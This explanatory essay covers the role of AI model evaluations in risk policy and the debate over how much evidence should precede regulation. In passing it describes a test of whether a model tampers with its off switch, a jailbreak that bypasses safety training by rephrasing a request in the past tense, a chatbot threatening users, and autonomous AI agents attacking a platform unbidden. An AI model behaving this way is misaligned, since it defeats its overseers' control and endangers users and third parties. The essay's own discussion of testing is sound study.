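# The role of empirical model evaluation in AI risk policy

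## What model evaluations are and how they reach policy

A model evaluation is a structured test of an AI model's behaviour, which people use as evidence about the model's abilities, its tendencies or the strength of its safeguards. The models tested are mostly general-purpose ones, such as the language models behind chatbots, which can write code, answer scientific questions and operate a computer. Models learn these skills in training, from very large amounts of data, and developers do not program each one in. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that the most advanced models often have skills their developers did not foresee, so finding those skills requires testing. Companies use evaluation results to decide whether to release a model and with what protections, and governments have begun to use them in deciding whether to intervene.

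Testers ask three different questions about a model, and the answers are easy to confuse.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers help it do its best. This help, called elicitation, can include refining the prompts, supplying software, allowing more attempts or training the model further. Without enough of it, a capable model can look harmless. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, a format borrowed from computer security training, testers hide a piece of text on a deliberately vulnerable system and give the model the tools to break in. The score is the share of these puzzles that the model solves.

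A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Shevlane and colleagues suggest testing, for example, whether a model resists attempts to shut it down. A tester might give the model a long task on a computer, leave a notice in its files that an operator will soon switch the system off, and count how often the model tampers with the off switch. The tester must not coax the model towards either choice, because that would spoil the measurement.

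A safeguard evaluation measures how well a model's protections withstand attempts to get round them. For example, developers train most chatbots to refuse requests for help with weapons, so testers make such requests and reword them if the model refuses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, cites work in which researchers got past a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

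If a model's safeguards make it refuse every question about explosives, it will score zero on a test of explosives chemistry even if it could answer every question correctly. For this reason, developers often give US government testers versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site.

### The main formats

Question sets require fewer resources than any other evaluation format. Testers give many models the same questions and compare their scores, often automatically. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, from the British government's testing body, UK AISI, describes such assessments as potentially broad but shallow, and useful as a baseline and for deciding where experts should investigate further. A known weakness of multiple-choice questions is that a model can sometimes find the right option through a shortcut, without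 having the skill the question is meant to measure.

Agent tasks come closer to real work. The tester gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and a goal that takes many steps to reach. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, treats these tests as a separate class with their own methodological problems. Grading is an obvious difficulty because a research plan, unlike a puzzle with a hidden password, has no right answer to check against. For such open-ended work, evaluators often rely on a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain.

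In expert red-teaming, specialists deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. A virologist or a hacker spends hours with it, following up on promising answers and changing tactics when one fails, which a fixed set of questions cannot do. But Bengio and colleagues report that the outcome can change significantly with the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attempts and the model's access to tools, and that some researchers doubt whether the method gives reproducible results.

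Human uplift trials measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Researchers give one group the model and another group, for example, only an internet connection, then compare how well they do the same task. If 30 of 100 participants succeed with the model and 20 of 100 succeed without it, the uplift is ten percentage points. These trials take longer and cost more than a question set, but they are the only one of the four formats that directly measures what the model adds for a human user.

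### From a score to a decision

Getting from a test result in any of these formats to a policy decision requires three inferences, each of which relies on an assumption that the test did not check.

Suppose a developer gives a model 100 multiple-choice questions about laboratory work with viruses and the model gets 80 right. Even as a measurement, this score is somewhat imprecise, because with 100 questions, chance in the selection of questions alone leaves a margin of error of about eight points either way.

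The developer now concludes that the model can help a person solve problems in a virus laboratory. This conclusion assumes that the questions are a good proxy for the real skill and that the model had not seen them in training. If the model had scored 20, the opposite conclusion would instead have assumed that the testers had drawn out its full ability.

Next comes the estimate of risk: people with bad intentions will be more likely to cause an outbreak. Now the assumptions concern the world outside the model. Somebody has to want to do it, and missing knowledge has to be what holds that person back, as opposed to missing materials or unsteady hands. What counts is also the marginal risk, meaning the risk that the model adds to what existing technology already makes possible. In its simplest form:

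extra harm per year = attempts per year × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × harm per success

An uplift trial can inform the bracket. It gives no information about the other two terms. Take invented figures, with a success rate that rises from 1% to 2%. If 20 people try each year, the model adds one successful attack every five years on average; if two people try, one every fifty. The test result is the same in both cases and the risk differs tenfold. (The formula also supposes that the model's existence does not itself tempt more people to try.)

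Last, a developer or government chooses a measure. The developer could withhold the model, filter its answers or vet its users. A government could instead tighten controls on laboratory supplies. Any choice assumes that the measure would work and that its benefit justifies the burden on legitimate users, such as medical researchers who want the same help. Weighing benefit against burden is partly a value judgement, which better testing will not remove. Bengio and colleagues note that no established mechanism exists for checking, before release, a developer's own decision that a risk is acceptable.

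The European Union has tried to regulate each step from testing a model to judging its risk. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, and more than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use elicitation that is at least state of the art and that matches what a potential misuser could manage. This rule concerns how well a test score reflects a model's ability. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the surrounding steps, in which a company writes scenarios of how each risk could come about in real conditions, tests the model against each risk, and then determines whether the risk is acceptable. The Code makes the assumptions behind these steps visible but cannot ensure that they are true.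 Bengio and colleagues find that test results before release often predict behaviour in use poorly, which they call the evaluation gap.

### Four uses in policy

Shevlane and colleagues compare model evaluation to the risk assessment tools that regulators of food, drugs, cars and airliners rely on. Evaluation results serve at least four purposes in AI policy, and a test that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

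The easiest thing for a test to show is that a problem exists, because one convincing success is enough. Bengio and colleagues mention a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. That figure is useful evidence for a legislator who doubted that models could do such work at all, but it doesn't show how much damage a criminal could do with the same agent.

Many developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, have published safety frameworks, which are rules for testing their models and acting on the results. Twelve companies issued or revised one in 2025. These frameworks typically use if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure if a model turns out to have a stated capability. The level of ability that triggers the measure is called a capability threshold. Developers have sometimes acted without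 proof that a model has the capability. In 2025, several added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

Testing can also be a condition for release. Shevlane and colleagues proposed that regulation could set a minimum period for evaluation before deployment, including time for outside researchers. The EU Code calls for assessments before a model reaches the market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It also requires independent external evaluators, with two exceptions described in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025): a company may go without them if its model is already proven comparably safe, or if it cannot secure any after reasonable efforts. Testing can also apply more narrowly, to government purchases. NIST, the US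 standards agency, has announced that its testing centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support evaluation when federal agencies buy AI. A test used as a condition for release has to support the conclusion that a model is safe enough, which is much harder than showing that it can do one alarming thing.

Monitoring after release picks up what earlier tests missed. Shevlane and colleagues support it because users find applications and prompts that no tester thought of, and because developers keep changing their models after launch. For open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, a test after release may be the only one an outside government can run. NIST reports that the US centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released that June. If a test at that stage gives a worrying result, the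 government can still warn users and inform other governments, but it cannot recall the files.

### Who does the testing

Developers run their own tests throughout. Shevlane and colleagues think nothing can replace this internal work, since a company's staff know how they built the model and have deeper access to it than any outsider. But the company loses sales if a bad result delays a launch, and it decides how much of the result to publish. This conflict of interest is the argument for independent assessors, which are outside bodies that test a model or check the developer's safety claims. Three such assessors come up often in policy debates.

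METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. It is best known for measuring the length and difficulty of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. It has also published a template safety framework for developers to fill in, based mainly on the safety chapter of the EU Code (METR, 2025).

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in early 2025. In an early account of its work, AISI reported publishing results for four large language models, running several tests of models before their release, releasing a free software framework for evaluations and starting joint testing with its American counterpart.

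That counterpart is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tests models under agreements with their developers. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced, and by then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Its brief is wider than safety. NIST also expects the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments, so the body that supplies evidence about risk has a stake in how other countries respond to it. (By the end of September 2026 NIST (2026) had begun to write the name as CAISSI.)

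### The evidence dilemma

Models change while they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, whereas major legislation usually takes years. Policymakers also depend on developers for much of their information, because developers hold the training data and internal test results. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early, on weak evidence, may entrench rules that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. In their review, they do not judge which is worse or make policy recommendations.

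David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made this argument about technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that a technology is easy to steer in its early stages, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify steering it, and that once the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote this passage as the part of his work that later writers cite most. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an essay in the UCLA Law Review, explains that the effects are hard to know early because a young technology is still changing, and that they become evident only as people build it, deploy it at scale and make it part of social and economic life, by which time many people depend on it.

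The two dilemmas differ slightly. Collingridge worried that the technology would become entrenched. Bengio and colleagues worry more about the rules, which can also outlive their usefulness if a government writes them too soon. A legislature that writes a testing requirement into law this year may find it hard to remove once companies, auditors and officials have organised their work around it.

Model evaluation addresses the first half of Collingridge's problem, since it is meant to reveal harms while a developer can still alter or withhold the model. Collingridge put more effort into the second half, seeking decisions that people could later correct without too much difficulty or expense. Genus and Stirling describe his further advice, which was to keep several technical options open, choose technologies that still perform acceptably when someone has made a mistake, and manage entrenchment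 before it sets in. By that standard, when evidence is thin, a staged release to a few customers is better than releasing a model's weights, which nobody can reverse.

A government can burden useful work to prevent a harm that would never have happened, or it can fail to act in time to prevent a real one. Only better evidence reduces both kinds of error. With tests of a given quality, a lower threshold for action means fewer failures to act in time but more needless burdens, and a higher threshold has the opposite effect.

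There are four views on how to sequence testing and policy. The first is that regulation should wait until there is solid evidence of harm. The second is that policy should not wait for test results, because harm may occur before there is proof of it. The third is that governments and developers should agree in advance which results will trigger which measures, so that nobody has to decide during a crisis. The fourth is that the law should first require developers to test their models and disclose what they find, and that stricter rules should wait for the results.

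## The view that regulation should wait for evidence

People who hold this view mostly accept that governments should regulate AI, but they want a risk to be demonstrated before governments impose burdensome or hard-to-reverse rules. A restriction imposes burdens as soon as it takes effect, but it helps only if the risk is real and the rule reduces it. If either condition fails, the public bears the burden without the benefit, and the mistake is hard to notice because nobody can identify the companies or medicines that would have existed without the rule.

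Encryption is a good historical example for people who think regulation should wait for evidence. In the 1990s the US government feared that criminals would use encryption software to hide from the police. It put export controls on the software, proposed a compulsory back door for investigators and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption became the foundation of online banking and shopping. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe this history in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They admit that there are also historical cases on the other side, such as the wider FBI surveillance that Americans accepted after terrorists began using dynamite.

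Existing laws would still apply to AI while regulators waited for evidence. Using a chatbot to commit fraud, for example, is already illegal. A rule aimed at the wrong danger can also do harm beyond its cost, by using up officials' attention or leading the public to believe they are safe.

### Casado's argument and the "Path" proposal

Martin Casado is a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), he argues that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems. He notes that every new computer system already falls under policies that governments have developed over decades. In his view, some of these policies worked, such as extending lawful interception to computers, while others,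 such as back doors in phones, failed every time. He expects the same failures with AI unless the risk has materially changed, and he thinks discussion of such a change still consists of "research questions and hypotheticals". He made a similar complaint to a US Senate forum in *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era* (2023), writing that people who predict the end of humanity offer little or no data.

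Casado gives two examples of false alarms. Many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release. Far more powerful models have since been in use for years, and he says their effects on security threats have been minimal. Many also feared that deepfakes would distort the 2024 US presidential election, but he knows of no meaningful case.

These examples show that some warnings were wrong, but they don't show that caution did much harm. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) reports that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages from February to November 2019 and found no evidence of misuse in that time. The precaution delayed the largest version by nine months. The election example also depends on how hard anyone looked for evidence. Casado said at a conference, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" and added that he hoped academics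 and technologists would inform policymakers in future (Fortune, 2024).

Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who was beside him at that event, had co-written a proposal that readers can easily mistake for his. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), written by seventeen researchers, also calls for evidence-based policy and studies of marginal risk. But the researchers ask for "a high evidentiary standard" only when policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". They want to move faster than Casado on less committal measures. They favour transparency requirements for advanced models, though they want more study of who should report what. They also want an early warning system, as soon as possible, that combines laboratory tests for dangerous capabilities with reports of actual misuse after release. Casado writes that AI appears "tremendously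 safe", but they expect significantly more powerful and risky models in the near future.

A hypothetical example shows why the standard of evidence might rise with the commitment. If a rule costs $100 million a year and would prevent a $10 billion disaster, it pays for itself when the disaster has at least a 1% chance of happening each year. A rule that works equally well but costs $1 million a year needs a chance of only 0.01%. A rule that a legislature cannot easily repeal will cost more than its first-year total, so it also needs stronger evidence. The proposal's weak point is that Bommasani and colleagues define neither "highly committal" nor the standard of evidence. A licensing system for new models would surely count as highly committal, but it is unclear whether a duty to run tests and publish the results would.

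### How to assess marginal risk

Seven of the seventeen had already worked on a method for the studies they were asking for. Kapoor and colleagues designed it for open-weight models, in response to a dispute over whether such models were dangerous because they could give accurate information about pathogens, when the same information was on the internet. They borrowed from threat modelling, a computer security technique, and set out six steps. The example below, which uses invented numbers, applies the steps to spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes a personalised email to trick somebody into giving up a password.

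1. Identify the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources he has. Here he is a fraudster with little technical skill who has a language model write to the employees of a large company.
2. Establish the existing risk. Without the model, suppose that 10,000 such emails give the fraudster control of ten accounts.
3. Describe the existing defences. Spam filters stop 9,500 of the emails. Of the 500 people who receive one, 4% type in their password, which makes 20, and a second login check protects half of those.
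4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Suppose a trial finds that emails written by the model fool 8% of recipients. The fraudster then gets 40 passwords and 20 accounts, so the model has added ten.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk. If the email provider improves its filters so that only 250 messages get through, the total falls back to ten accounts, although somebody has had to pay for the better filter.
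6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. This calculation assumes that the fraudster still sends 10,000 emails. If the model lets him send 100,000 for the same effort, and the filters have not improved, he gets 200 accounts.

In this example the number of emails sent, which no trial can measure, matters far more than the trial's result.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to a 2023 study of AI and spear phishing. They found that it described the threat clearly but did not analyze whether the emails could get past the protections built into email services and operating systems. Of the seven misuse studies they reviewed, each on a different threat, six were incomplete in some similar way. They stress that an incomplete study may still be right, but that it does not by itself show an increased risk.

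Assessing marginal risk does not always favour waiting. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from open models for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open models made them much easier for non-experts to produce, and victims had already suffered. For automated searches for software vulnerabilities, they judged the marginal risk to be low, partly because defenders could use the same tools. They made that judgement in February 2024, when they knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used open models in this way, so it is weak evidence about the much more capable models of 2026.

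Casado uses the term "marginal risk" more narrowly, to mean a new class of risk that requires a "paradigmatic shift in policy". His example is the internet worm. Kapoor and colleagues' definition covers ten extra stolen accounts, but Casado's probably does not, since fraud law and spam filters already deal with stolen accounts. A government that adopted his definition could find no marginal risk even if an old crime became ten times as common.

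Even in the broader sense, the result depends on the baseline. If assessors compare each new model with the one before it, each increase in risk may look small while the total keeps growing. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method also does not weigh the risk of releasing a model against the benefits, and that it cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of.

### Resilience instead of restriction

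Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic policy. Their argument about evidence depends on what they call speculative risks, whose true probability may be zero and where further research could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course or it wasn't, and further measurements gave the answer. By contrast, no measurement can reveal whether a nuclear war will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophe from an AI system that pursues the wrong goals a speculative risk, like the asteroid.

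Narayanan and Kapoor reject multiplying the probability of such a catastrophe by the damage it would do, as in the disaster example above, because nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability. Insurers can count past car accidents, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes, and personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of legitimacy, arguing that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The objection about probability weakens the "Path" proposal less than it seems to, because one can still say, without knowing the probability of a disaster, that the rule costing $100 million needs more evidence than the rule costing $1 million.

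Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. In the case of phishing, a request for a persuasive email usually doesn't reveal whether it comes from a marketing department or a thief, so a rule that models must refuse would either block honest users or miss dishonest ones. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work no matter who wrote the message. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would similarly put the controls on dangerous materials and equipment. They oppose licences for powerful models and bans on open weights because they think such limits are hard to enforce and would leave society dependent on a few companies. A flaw in one model would then expose the many products that rely on it.

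Narayanan and Kapoor support some government action, such as transparency requirements, compulsory reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. They also argue that policymakers should judge any AI policy partly by how much evidence it produces, and they call rules that produce evidence "evidence-seeking policies". A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, observes that their case for waiting does not extend to laws against harms that already exist, such as deepfakes.

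The asteroid comparison also supports their opponents' case. Astronomers settled the question about YR4 because they already had telescopes and were using them to observe the asteroid. If no one makes equivalent observations of AI systems, a speculative risk stays speculative until it fades or causes harm.

In May 2026, in the essay that recalls the fight over encryption, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that a restriction needs stronger justification the more it has of three features: it acts on harms that have not yet happened, it burdens people who are not responsible for them, and it bypasses the normal legislative process. They placed a rumoured executive order on voluntary testing before release low on this scale, and thought that such testing, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. They also conceded that resilience is politically difficult because it requires many agencies to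 legislate, spend and cooperate, and the US government has so far done little of this.

### What Newsom's veto said about evidence

The best-known official use of this language came with California Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of Senate Bill 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee them.

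In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill selected models. It applied to the largest and most expensive ones, whatever people used them for, and he thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues had already written that no solid evidence supported the thresholds in laws that select models by the computing power used to train them.

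Newsom refused to "settle for a solution that is not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. But he also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. A trajectory analysis is a study of where capabilities are heading, so he was asking for a well-founded forecast, which is a lower standard than demonstrated harm. His position is therefore closer to the "Path" proposal than to Casado's. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), he turned to a group of experts for help with the analysis, including Fei-Fei Li, one of the seventeen.

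Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, rejected the suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis. In a California State Senate press release, he said that leading AI experts had helped draft it and that the companies acknowledged the risks were real and growing. He and Newsom were partly talking about different things, because Wiener's evidence showed that experts were worried, while Newsom wanted evidence that this particular rule would catch the right models.

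### What would count as enough

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, responded to the calls for evidence in 2024 by arguing that people who sincerely want evidence-based rules should say which findings would make them support one. If they refuse, it argued, others may reasonably suspect that they want no rules at all. Critics of these calls often point out that tobacco companies used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation.

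Casado's article does not name such a finding. His model of a genuine marginal risk is the internet worm, which became convincing by causing billions of dollars of damage. Anyone who applied his test in the same way would recognise the next such risk only after it had done damage. In January 2026, a16z's *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used* repeated that new laws should clearly define marginal risks, again without specifying a level. Bommasani and colleagues come closer. They propose a blueprint that matches possible conditions to policy responses, and the conditions can include "specific model capabilities", so a test result could be enough without any harm. But they left the blueprint for others to fill in.

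On cyberattacks, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that restricting access to AI tools would be counterproductive unless the balance between attackers and defenders changed. By May 2026 they thought AI might upset this balance, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They accepted that limits on access might help in the short run, but they preferred spending on defence because they believed open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones. Their position therefore depends less on proof of danger than on whether a restriction would work, which a test showing that a model is dangerous would not settle.

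Two months later, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own, as Fortune reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Attacks by AI agents are therefore no longer hypothetical. This one still doesn't automatically meet Casado's test, since human hackers have broken into companies for decades and he could say that existing law covers the damage. The method of Kapoor and colleagues doesn't fit the case well either, because they wrote it for intentional misuse and its first step is to name the malicious actor, whereas no person had ordered this attack.

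The dispute about evidence is also a dispute about who has to produce it. Casado puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a new rule, and the argument from liberty supports him, because a state that restricts people owes them a justification. In medicine, a company must show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, partly because the company has the drug, the data and the profit. AI developers are in a similar position. If the public must prove the danger but the companies have most of the evidence, the companies will usually benefit from the lack of proof. The best reply is that safety is harder to prove for a general-purpose model than for a drug. A drug has a few intended uses that a trial can cover, but a general-purpose model has thousands, so a developer who had to prove all of them safe could never release anything.

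Neither argument settles who should have to measure the risk. If governments may impose new duties only after someone has demonstrated a marginal risk, and required testing is itself a new duty, the demonstration depends on voluntary testing. Some developers have signed agreements with the US testing centre, but a company can decline to sign, and it is most likely to decline when it expects a bad result. Casado's rule, read literally, is circular in this way. The "Path" proposal mostly avoids the problem, as do Narayanan and Kapoor, because they support at least some transparency requirements before the evidence is in. They can argue that a duty to measure is less burdensome than a ban and easier to repeal.

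That duty still burdens companies, especially small ones, and it can become entrenched too. Without it, though, outside researchers would lack some of the numbers in the phishing example. Only the developer can see how many suspicious emails people ask its model to write, and only the email provider knows how many its filters stop.

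## The view that policy should not wait for test results

People who hold this view also want evidence, but they don't think a government must have it before acting. They argue that the evidence about AI is lopsided as well as incomplete, so waiting doesn't fill the gaps, and that some harms might be irreversible by the time anyone proved them.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the first argument at length in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. The three computer scientists were replying to Casado, Newsom and the "Path" proposal, among others. They agree that policymakers need evidence, but argue that if a government demands a great deal of it before passing any rule, even one requiring companies to disclose more, it will find that evidence harder to get.

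### Why the evidence is lopsided

Suppose that two AI products each do $1 billion of harm a year. One is a chatbot, and anybody can document its harm by typing questions into it. The harm from the other shows up only in records that the company keeps private. A government that acts only on published findings will regulate the chatbot and leave the other product alone. Waiting for more evidence would do little to correct this, because most of the new evidence would also be about the chatbot.

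Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Casper and colleagues recount that Microsoft fixed the problem and moved on without publishing a report on the technical and organisational choices behind it. Nobody was hurt, but other developers could not learn from the mistake. Companies also have a legal reason not to put such problems in writing. Casper and colleagues quote a warning from a legal website that an engineer's email about a possible design fault can later help the other side in court. A company that heeds this warning will have fewer records to hand over, even if a law later requires disclosure.

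Some harms are also easier to measure than others. A developer can quite easily train a language model not to insult a demographic group, and a test that counts insults will show an improvement. The same model may still describe members of that group in subtly less favourable terms, which is much harder to detect. Even tests designed to measure safety can miss it. Casper and colleagues cite a review of safety benchmarks (standardised tests), which found that many of them mainly reflected a model's general capability. A developer could improve its score on such a test simply by building a more capable model.

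Unprecedented disasters leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think the successes contributed to the neglect of safety warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a one in ten chance of failure on each flight would still complete nine in a row about 39% of the time.

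It also matters who does the research. Most AI researchers come from a handful of countries, and a fairness test designed around American ideas of race and gender may not cover caste in India. Many researchers also have ties to the companies. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study which found that 88% of AI faculty at a few prestigious universities had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them. It also cites an analysis of 100 prominent AI papers, only 2% of which mentioned any potential negative effects of the technology.

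These findings vary in strength. A professor who once accepted a company grant did not necessarily change a result because of it, and the newest of the 100 papers dates from 2019, before the current generation of chatbots. Casper and colleagues also describe only biases that understate risk, although some biases probably exaggerate it, since researchers get more attention when a model misbehaves in a test than when it follows instructions. But other researchers can repeat a published test and find the exaggeration, whereas they cannot check an incident that a company never disclosed. Selective disclosure is therefore the most convincing of these biases and the least likely to be corrected over time.

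### The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues think calls for more evidence have often served to delay regulation. They draw on *Merchants of Doubt*, a history by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway that covers tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each case, companies promoted biased science that cast doubt on the danger, then told the public and legislators that it was too early to act.

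To support this view, Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess the sources of three unattributed quotations. In one, a cancer doctor tells Congress in 1965 not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer, who argued against action on climate change. The third is from a 2024 letter to Newsom in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047.

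The quotations sound alike, but scientists knew far more about the danger in some of these cases than in others. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so the doctor was asking for evidence that already existed. The tobacco industry also had inside knowledge of the danger. S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s, helped organise the company's campaign of delay. He later broke with the company and wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "usually the first reaction of the guilty". According to Hiscott, the company was concealing evidence about the dangers of smoking at the time.

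Climate change around 1990 is closer to the situation with AI. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, observe that scientists agreed less firmly then than now that humans were the cause. Small island states did not want to wait for agreement. "The proof, we fear, will kill us," Vanuatu's ambassador told negotiators in 1991. Someone could have asked for more evidence in good faith that year, and the delay would have done as much damage as if the request had been a stalling tactic.

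The comparison with AI holds best on incentives. The companies have private information about their products, pay for much of the research and would often gain from delay. It fails in other respects. Doctors could count the smokers who had died, whereas an AI catastrophe is still a prediction. And as Hiscott points out, some leaders of AI companies talk openly about the dangers of what they are building. She offers the cynical explanation that they want to look like the only people who can solve the problem, so that governments will let them help write the rules. Even if she is right, this tactic differs from denial and calls for a different defence, such as independent testers who don't rely on the companies for advice.

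The comparison also includes only cases in which the warnings were right. Casado could answer with GPT-2, where they were wrong. Sceptics respond to false alarms and real ones in much the same words, so a reader can't tell from those words whether a warning is right.

Casper and colleagues go further and accuse some advocates of a conflict of interest. They report that five of the seventeen researchers behind the "Path" proposal, including a vice president at Meta and several founders of AI companies, had business affiliations that the article did not disclose. In October 2024 the researchers added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, without naming any. Readers should have had this information. But the proposal called for more transparency from developers and an early warning system, which people trying to hide a danger would be unlikely to do. Casper and colleagues also warn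 against treating everyone who calls for evidence as a single camp, and they thank two of the seventeen for discussing their paper with them.

### Irreversible harm and the burden of proof

The precautionary argument is about irreversible harms, such as a pandemic started with a model's help or the permanent loss of human control over AI systems. By contrast, if a chatbot gives bad tax advice, its developer can correct the chatbot and compensate the customers.

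Such a harm can be foreseeable even if it has never happened. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, gives the example of Mount St. Helens, which geologists expected to erupt although it had been quiet for over a century. But the geologists understood how volcanoes work and could measure the earthquakes beneath this one. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI have less theory and fewer measurements to go on. Druzin and colleagues classify loss of control as a threat whose existence scientists dispute.

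Environmental lawyers have argued for decades about how governments should treat uncertain threats, and they distinguish between a weak and a strong form of the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration, which 172 countries adopted in 1992, contains the standard example of the weak form. It states that when damage might be serious or irreversible, governments should not put off cost-effective measures merely because the science is uncertain.

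Critics usually object that the weak form has too little content. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts it but calls it a truism, since people buy smoke alarms without being certain of a fire. It permits governments to act but doesn't specify what they should do. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only further research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public about the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. The weak form still contradicts Casado's position that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand the marginal risk.

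Another objection is that a law based on weak evidence may entrench a mistake, such as a compulsory test that no longer measures anything important. An expiry date would help, although the auditors paid to run the test would probably lobby to renew it. But delay also causes entrenchment, as Collingridge warned, because customers come to depend on untested models in the meantime.

The strong form puts the burden of proof on the developer. In the Wingspread Statement of 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental activists declared that the proponent of a potentially harmful activity should bear this burden, "rather than the public". Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends a narrower version, in which products that pose serious threats are regulated by default, even if scientists don't fully understand the threats, and the company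 must show why its product should be exempt.

Sunstein rejects the strong form of the precautionary principle as "literally paralyzing" because every option carries some risk, including regulation. If a regulator blocks a model that might help somebody make a weapon, it also blocks the model's use in medical research, and some patients may die for lack of a treatment, so the regulator cannot prove that the ban is safe. Sunstein thinks people overlook the risks of regulation because they feel losses more strongly than gains they never received. Druzin and colleagues quote a similar argument from the legal scholar John McGinnis, who considers the benefits of AI certain and the existential risk unproven.

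Sachs replies that his version allows for such trade-offs. It does not apply to trivial dangers or to those without credible evidence. A legislature could ask a company to prove only that its product's benefits exceed its risks, and the default restriction could be as mild as a warning label. He points out that US law already treats new medicines this way. His example of the opposite approach is the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which required the US government to prove that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" before restricting it, and did not require routine risk assessments. Manufacturers had little reason to look for dangers that could get their products restricted, and thirty-five years later, Sachs writes, basic toxicity data was still missing for the vast majority of chemicals in products such as toys and cookware.

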